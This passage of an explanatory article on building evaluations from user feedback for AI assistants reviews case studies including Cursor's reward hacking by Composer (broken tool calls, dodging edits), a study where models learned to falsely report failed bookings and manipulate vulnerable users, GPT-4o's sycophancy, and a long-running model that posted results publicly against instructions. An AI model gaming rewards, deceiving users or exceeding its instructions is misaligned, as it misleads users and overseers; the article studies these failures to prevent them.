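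The satisfaction gain that accompanied offline improvements also varied across Nubank's products. The debt assistant's offline failures fell by only 3.5 points, but its satisfaction score rose by 40. The credit-limit assistant cut two kinds of failure by 15 and 11 points, but its satisfaction score rose by only 4.5. A team that used the debt assistant's results to predict the credit-limit assistant's satisfaction gain would have greatly overestimated it.

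Schultzberg (2026) argues in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that before a team can skip A/B tests, it needs a record of past changes of the same kind showing that offline gains predict online gains. A judge that agrees with people on individual answers isn't enough.

Random error in both measurements makes this relationship look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example of a support assistant, the true offline gains explain 60% of the variation in the true online gains, but a team that compared the raw results would find only 24%. The paper gives a correction that subtracts the known measurement error, but it doesn't remove a judge's bias. If a judge misses slightly more good answers from the new version than from the old, a real improvement of 2 points can look like a loss of a quarter of a point, and adding test cases makes the team more confident in the wrong result.

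In the same example, with 200 past launches and a 10% limit on the risk of releasing a harmful change, the team could release a version without an A/B test only if it gained about 3 points offline. Of all changes, 14% would gain that much, 6% would score badly enough to drop, and the other 80% would still need an A/B test. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 real tests of news headlines, using a judge's ratings of how informative the headlines were. The ratings explained about 2% of the variation in clicks, and the method sent every headline to an A/B test. This is a harsh example because the judge wasn't measuring what made people click, but a shop that scores politeness and hopes for fewer refund disputes may be making the same mistake.

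A team that skips A/B tests and releases changes based on offline scores alone can no longer tell whether those scores still predict online results. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of the changes that would otherwise skip the test.

The shop has far fewer than 200 past A/B tests. For now, it can use offline scores to drop bad versions and choose which to try next, but it can't take a good score as proof that customers will benefit.

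### Choosing cases to fit the question

The shop needs different sets of cases because its questions are different:

| Question | What to run |
| --- | --- |
| Has the 60-day refund answer come back? | The regression suite of past failures |
| Can the assistant change an address yet? | The capability suite |
| How often will customers get a wrong answer after a change of model? | A random sample of recent conversations, replayed |
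| Does the new model fail in ways nobody has seen? | The same replayed sample, with someone reading the replies |
| Could anyone get a refund without an identity check? | Deliberate attacks, and a check in ordinary code |
| Will fewer customers dispute their refunds? | An A/B test |

A random sample can't replace the suite of past failures. If outdated refund answers occur in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two of them, too few to show whether a fix worked. The suite can include ten versions of that question and run each one five times.

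The sample should be recent. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many behaviours varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, though prompt changes during the same period may explain part of this. The shop could draw a new sample each month and run both the old and new versions on it, so that it doesn't mistake the effects of a busy holiday season for a decline in the assistant.

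When a replayed conversation fails, the engineer can copy it into the regression suite but should leave it in the sample. Removing failures would make the sample too easy, and adding extra complaints would make it too hard. After release, the shop can run the same checks on live conversations, as Commey recommends, and compare the failure rate with the forecast. If the forecast was 2% and the live rate is 4%, the engineer should look first at how the replay differs from the live product, then at whether customers have started asking about something new.

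## Do products improve when the loop is run?

Some products have measurably improved after their makers began acting on user feedback. In most published cases, though, the team both trained a model on the feedback and tested with it, so the improvement can't be attributed to testing alone. Training on feedback can also teach a model to please users at the expense of giving them correct answers.

### Two uses of the same complaint

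The engineer uses the customer's angry refund complaint only to find the conversation, and takes the test's criterion from the returns policy. The shop could instead score each answer by how customers react and adjust the assistant to raise the score. In machine learning, such a score is called a reward, and training a model to increase it is called reinforcement learning.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask for a refund after the 30-day window has closed. If the assistant correctly declines, 10 of them click thumbs-up and 100 click thumbs-down. If it wrongly promises a refund, 150 click thumbs-up and 5 click thumbs-down, because customers don't find out until a week later that they won't get one. If each thumbs-up counts as +1 and each thumbs-down as −1, the correct answer scores −90 and the wrong one +145. Training on that reward would teach the assistant to promise these refunds, even though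 the refund test fails every answer that does.

Some teams take a middle approach and train the model on staff corrections of bad answers. A person still decides what a right answer is, but the team uses the corrected answers to change the product instead of adding them to the test suite.

### Airbnb: corrections from support staff

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a trial of this kind at Airbnb. Forty support workers answered customers' messages with help from a model that suggested two replies. For each case, the worker marked which suggestion was better, whether they used it and why, which retrieved documents were relevant, and what information was missing. They annotated more than 5,000 cases, about 11 per worker per day, and stayed about as productive as colleagues who weren't annotating.

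The team retrained its search and writing models on these notes. It compared them with the existing models and with models trained on annotations that people had made afterwards, away from the live conversations:

| Measure | Existing models | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on live annotations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant documents found in the first 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
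| Share of the first 8 results that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person would cite (0 to 1) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

People preferred the retrained model's reply in 60% of comparisons and the old model's in 33%. Support workers adopted suggestions 4.5% more often than before.

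Depending on the measure, the offline annotations alone produced between 41% and 70% of the gain. The live annotations probably had an advantage in producing the rest, because the test cases were the most recent tenth of the live data. The live-trained models had therefore learned from the same kind of notes that the test used as its answers. The live process had a clearer benefit in speed, taking weeks to update a model instead of three months.

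The trial shows that corrections from trained staff are good training material, but it provides little evidence about regression suites. It measured outcomes only for support workers, so it doesn't establish whether customers got their problems solved more often.

Another experiment at Airbnb shows that even experts' preferences can mislead. When the team trained the writing model on replies that workers had clearly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but overlap with the right sources fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it trained only on preferred replies that workers had also adopted, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but overlap rose to 0.137. Workers may check a reply more carefully when they are about to send it to a customer.

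The timing of the notes mattered less than the team expected, and workers could leave most of the annotation until after they had replied. Only the notes on missing information were more reliable when workers wrote them during the conversation. Reviewers' agreement on these was 76.5%, compared with 63.9% for notes written afterward.

### NVIDIA: two faults out of many

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo AI, an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about company matters. In its first three months, users gave it 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. The researchers found two faults in the thumbs-down responses that they could fix by training smaller models.

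One type of error was in routing, where the assistant sends each question to one of seven specialist components. It sent "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The other type was in rewriting, where the assistant rephrases the question before searching. It expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services."

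For routing, the new model was as accurate as the old one, at 96%, and about a tenth of the size, and response time fell from 0.26 seconds to 0.08. For rewriting, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, and response time fell from 1.9 seconds to 1.1.

These gains are mainly in cost and speed, and the speed gain is small for the user. The two repairs together save about one second of the roughly 12 the assistant previously took to answer a question.

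The accuracy figures are also weak evidence that the faults are gone. Only 32 of the 761 routing examples (4%) were corrected mistakes, so a router that got all 32 wrong could still score 96%. The rewriting score comes from about 500 questions that a model wrote, along with the training questions, by imitating four real failures. If the two scores came from independent samples, a gap of 3.7 points would arise by chance about 17% of the time.

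Routing and rewriting errors accounted for only about 8% of the thumbs-down, so fixing them all would have removed around 42 of the 495. Shukla and colleagues conclude that searching, ranking and answer writing need more work. They don't compare ratings before and after the repairs. A team can easily choose the faults it knows how to fix over the ones that affect the most users, which is why the shop's engineer ranked failure categories by weighted count and harm before building anything.

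The judge that searched for routing errors also needed close checking. Of the 140 questions it flagged, 32 (23%) turned out to be routing errors. The paper says the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but that figure matches the share of its flags that were wrong.

### Loops with tests at the centre

Microsoft now sells the loop as part of Foundry, its platform for building agents. In Microsoft's November 2026 description, a schedule or a quality alert starts each round. The team first rules out causes that no prompt change can fix, such as a failing tool, a surge of a new kind of request, or a change to the grader. The system then samples recent traces into a dataset, and people review the labels. Agent Optimizer tries different instructions, tool descriptions and models. An engineer reviews the best candidate, which must pass a held-out regression suite before it reaches customers.

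This design has most of the safeguards the shop needs, but it is too new to have much of a track record. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) reports that the optimizer was still in preview in November.

Microsoft's own figures come from benchmarks. *Learning agent skills from production traces* (Komma, Kim and colleagues) describes a related tool that reads traces and writes a "skill", a file of extra instructions for the agent. In its example, a customer asked to cancel a $33 order placed four hours earlier. The agent promised a full refund, although its prompt specified a $5 fee after two hours. The system logged no error, but other traces from the same week contained the same mistake.

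On internal benchmarks modelled on common company tasks, the learned skills raised agents' scores by an average of 9.2 points. The largest gain on questions that were new to the agents was 19.9 points. The tool can also write its own grading criteria when a team has none, and these pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs. The developer decides whether to use a new skill, so they can still catch a misleading result.

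NVIDIA (2026) has a similar tutorial built around a fictional company. A user asks the assistant to draft a message, and the assistant also sends it without asking. The developer writes a test for this, changes the instructions, and runs the new version on the development tasks and on held-out tasks. According to an AI-generated summary on the page, the same method cut malformed tool calls from 142 to zero at Dassault Systèmes, an engineering-software company. That result covers six scenarios and, like Microsoft's, measures the agent on tests.

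Descript, a video-editing company, comes closest to running this loop. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a suite that replays real users' projects and grades the results against written criteria. Within six hours of a model change, engineers learn how it affects quality, cost, speed and errors. Signs of user dissatisfaction now drive the process. The published summary of the talk gives no figure for how much the product improved, so the known benefit is that engineers learn the effects of a model change sooner.

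### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) gives an unusually full account of a company turning failures in use into tests. It describes a model that can work alone on a problem for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring.

The model did things that the existing tests had not covered. In one case, it was told to post results only to the company's Slack, but it published them on a public GitHub page, following the benchmark's general instructions. Unlike earlier models, which had given up at technical barriers, it kept looking for ways past them.

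OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low-severity. The company restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

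OpenAI reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, but it gives no numbers. The monitor and the extra training were introduced at the same time as the tests, so they may explain the quiet weeks just as well. The replay checked the monitor, but imperfectly, because a model doesn't always repeat the same action. The evidence about coverage is stronger. Before OpenAI gave more people access, a small, watched release revealed a kind of failure that the old suite had missed.

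Ratings might not have revealed the problem, because a user who got a good result could easily have clicked thumbs-up without noticing that the model had also posted it elsewhere.

### Cursor: acceptance as a reward

The company behind Cursor, a code editor, uses its users' reactions as the training signal itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how this works for Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

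0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model gets the highest expected reward by making no suggestion when it estimates *p* to be lower. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 250 of every 1,000 suggestions before, they would now see 790 and accept about 253, with about 210 fewer unwanted suggestions interrupting them. That is an improvement for programmers, though acceptance doesn't show whether the code was good.

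GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate with Copilot, its programming assistant, and that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which the system turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs it on evaluation suites to check for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

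Most of the other cases lack live results like these. But part of Composer's reward comes from its edits and from users' responses, so the A/B test probably measured much the same things the training was meant to improve. Faster responses could also explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction.

Composer also learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work:

- The training program threw away examples with an invalid tool call. The model learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those never cost it anything. The team now counts them as failures.
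- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and code it didn't write couldn't lose points. The model learned to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits. The team noticed the falling number of edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

The shop could create the same problem by scoring only the conversations the assistant finishes itself. An assistant trained on that score would learn to pass every difficult customer to a person.

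Jackson and colleagues answer that real users are harder to fool than simulated ones, and that each trick works like a bug report on the training system. This argument is reasonable for code when a programmer may find out within the hour that an edit doesn't work. It is much weaker for the refund customer, who learned the truth nine days later, and for bugs that nobody notices for months.

### Rewarding longer conversations

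Early evidence that some user signals reward bad behaviour comes from BlenderBot, Meta's research chatbot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained models on 3.1 million messages BlenderBot had sent to the public, to predict how a person would react to a reply. One model predicted whether the person would write back, another whether they would write at least 20 words, and a third whether they would respond with joy in five words or more. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies to each message, and a model picked the one with the best predicted reaction.

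| What the program looked for | Crowdworkers' preference over the standard reply | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (standard BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The person writes back | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The person writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The person responds with joy | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

The preference column is the share of comparisons the new reply won, minus the share it lost. Choosing replies that kept people talking made more of the replies controversial, perhaps because people are likely to answer when provoked. Choosing replies that drew a long answer left the controversial share unchanged but made more replies unfriendly. Crowdworkers still liked that version best, so anyone testing preference alone would have chosen it.

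The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per version. With that many, the rise from 17% to 24.5% would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the fall to 8.5% about 1% of the time, so the harm is likely but not certain. Pang and colleagues also left the chatbot itself unchanged, and the programs only picked among replies it could already produce. Training a model on the same signals could shift its replies further.

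If a shop counted long conversations as successes, it would have the simpler problem that some of the longest are with customers who have repeatedly asked for a human agent.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other models played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the model on the ratings after each round and repeated the process until the average rating stopped rising.

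In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the assistant admitted the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users described a harmful habit they wanted to continue, and the model learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds.

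The researchers then made the harmful-habits setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging those habits. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background, such as signs that they were easily persuaded, and behaved properly with everyone else. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of these users.

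The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, though it improved scores on safety tests. Using an LLM judge to filter out bad conversations before training worked somewhat better, but the model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

The experiment can't show how common this would be in a real product. The researchers designed the simulated users so that harmful answers would sometimes earn approval, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users give such ratings, which is plausible. In the booking setting, those users don't have to be vulnerable, because nobody can give a low rating to a failure they can't see.

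### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI released a model with a milder form of the same fault. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

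OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of the user. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

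The update then went through the usual checks before release:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those of behaviour |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

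The numbers were good, but a few testers had unfavorable impressions of the update. OpenAI released it and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

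The A/B test missed the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the product. All of these record whether users liked the model, and the new reward had trained it to be liked. Adding more users would only have made the misleading result more certain. The offline evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but they covered too little to detect sycophancy, and the only warning came from the uneasy testers.

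It is less clear how much the ratings were to blame. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison with the same update without the reward based on those ratings. It also found that memory worsened sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It now treats behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when the A/B results are good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to consider an early trial phase for volunteers. User feedback led directly to the new tests, but only after the whole user base had received the faulty version.

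The company could have written those tests before users complained, because its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The shop can likewise write a refund test from its returns policy.

### Do reviewed tests avoid these harms?

A defender of the method can point out that all of these harms came from rewarding a reaction directly. In the shop's loop, a person reads the conversation, decides whether the answer was wrong, and writes the criterion from the policy. When the customer insists on 60 days, the test case requires the assistant to disagree politely, whereas a rating would reward agreement. The refund test also checks the order system, and a similar check would have exposed the false claims in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment.

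This is a good argument, and a reason for the shop to keep ratings out of its criteria. But none of these studies compares a product trained on ratings with the same product repaired through reviewed tests, so the argument rests on how the methods work. The bias can also return at several points.

Bias can enter when the team chooses which conversations to read. Customers don't complain when a chatbot flatters them, or when it has just told them about a refund that the shop will later refuse. An evaluation suite built only from thumbs-down conversations would have had few cases of sycophancy, however carefully someone reviewed each one.

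The resulting suite can then become a reward, and optimizing for its total score can push the assistant in the wrong direction even if every case is correct. Suppose the shop has 30 cases from refund complaints. In 27, the assistant wrongly refused a refund, and the customer complained at once. In the other three, it wrongly promised one. A prompt that tells the assistant to grant every refund would pass 90% of the suite. An engineer would probably notice the problem, but a program that tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the one with the highest score would select that prompt. A regression suite drawn from the same complaints would have the same imbalance, so it wouldn't stop the release.

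User approval can also enter a test through its pass criterion. If an LLM judge decides whether a reply would satisfy the customer, the test measures approval, with a model's guess in place of a real rating. The same happens if a reviewer reads an angry comment about a correct refusal and writes a test that requires a softer answer. Each criterion therefore needs a source other than the complaint, such as a written policy, a database record or an expert's decision.

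Finally, a team can do all of this well and still go wrong if it chooses between versions by their thumbs-up rate, which pleasant but wrong answers can raise. The shop should include a measure that such answers can't improve, such as refund disputes counted a few weeks later. For every batch of complaints, someone from customer service can also read 50 conversations that ended in a thumbs-up and look for customers who were happy with an answer the shop will have to take back.
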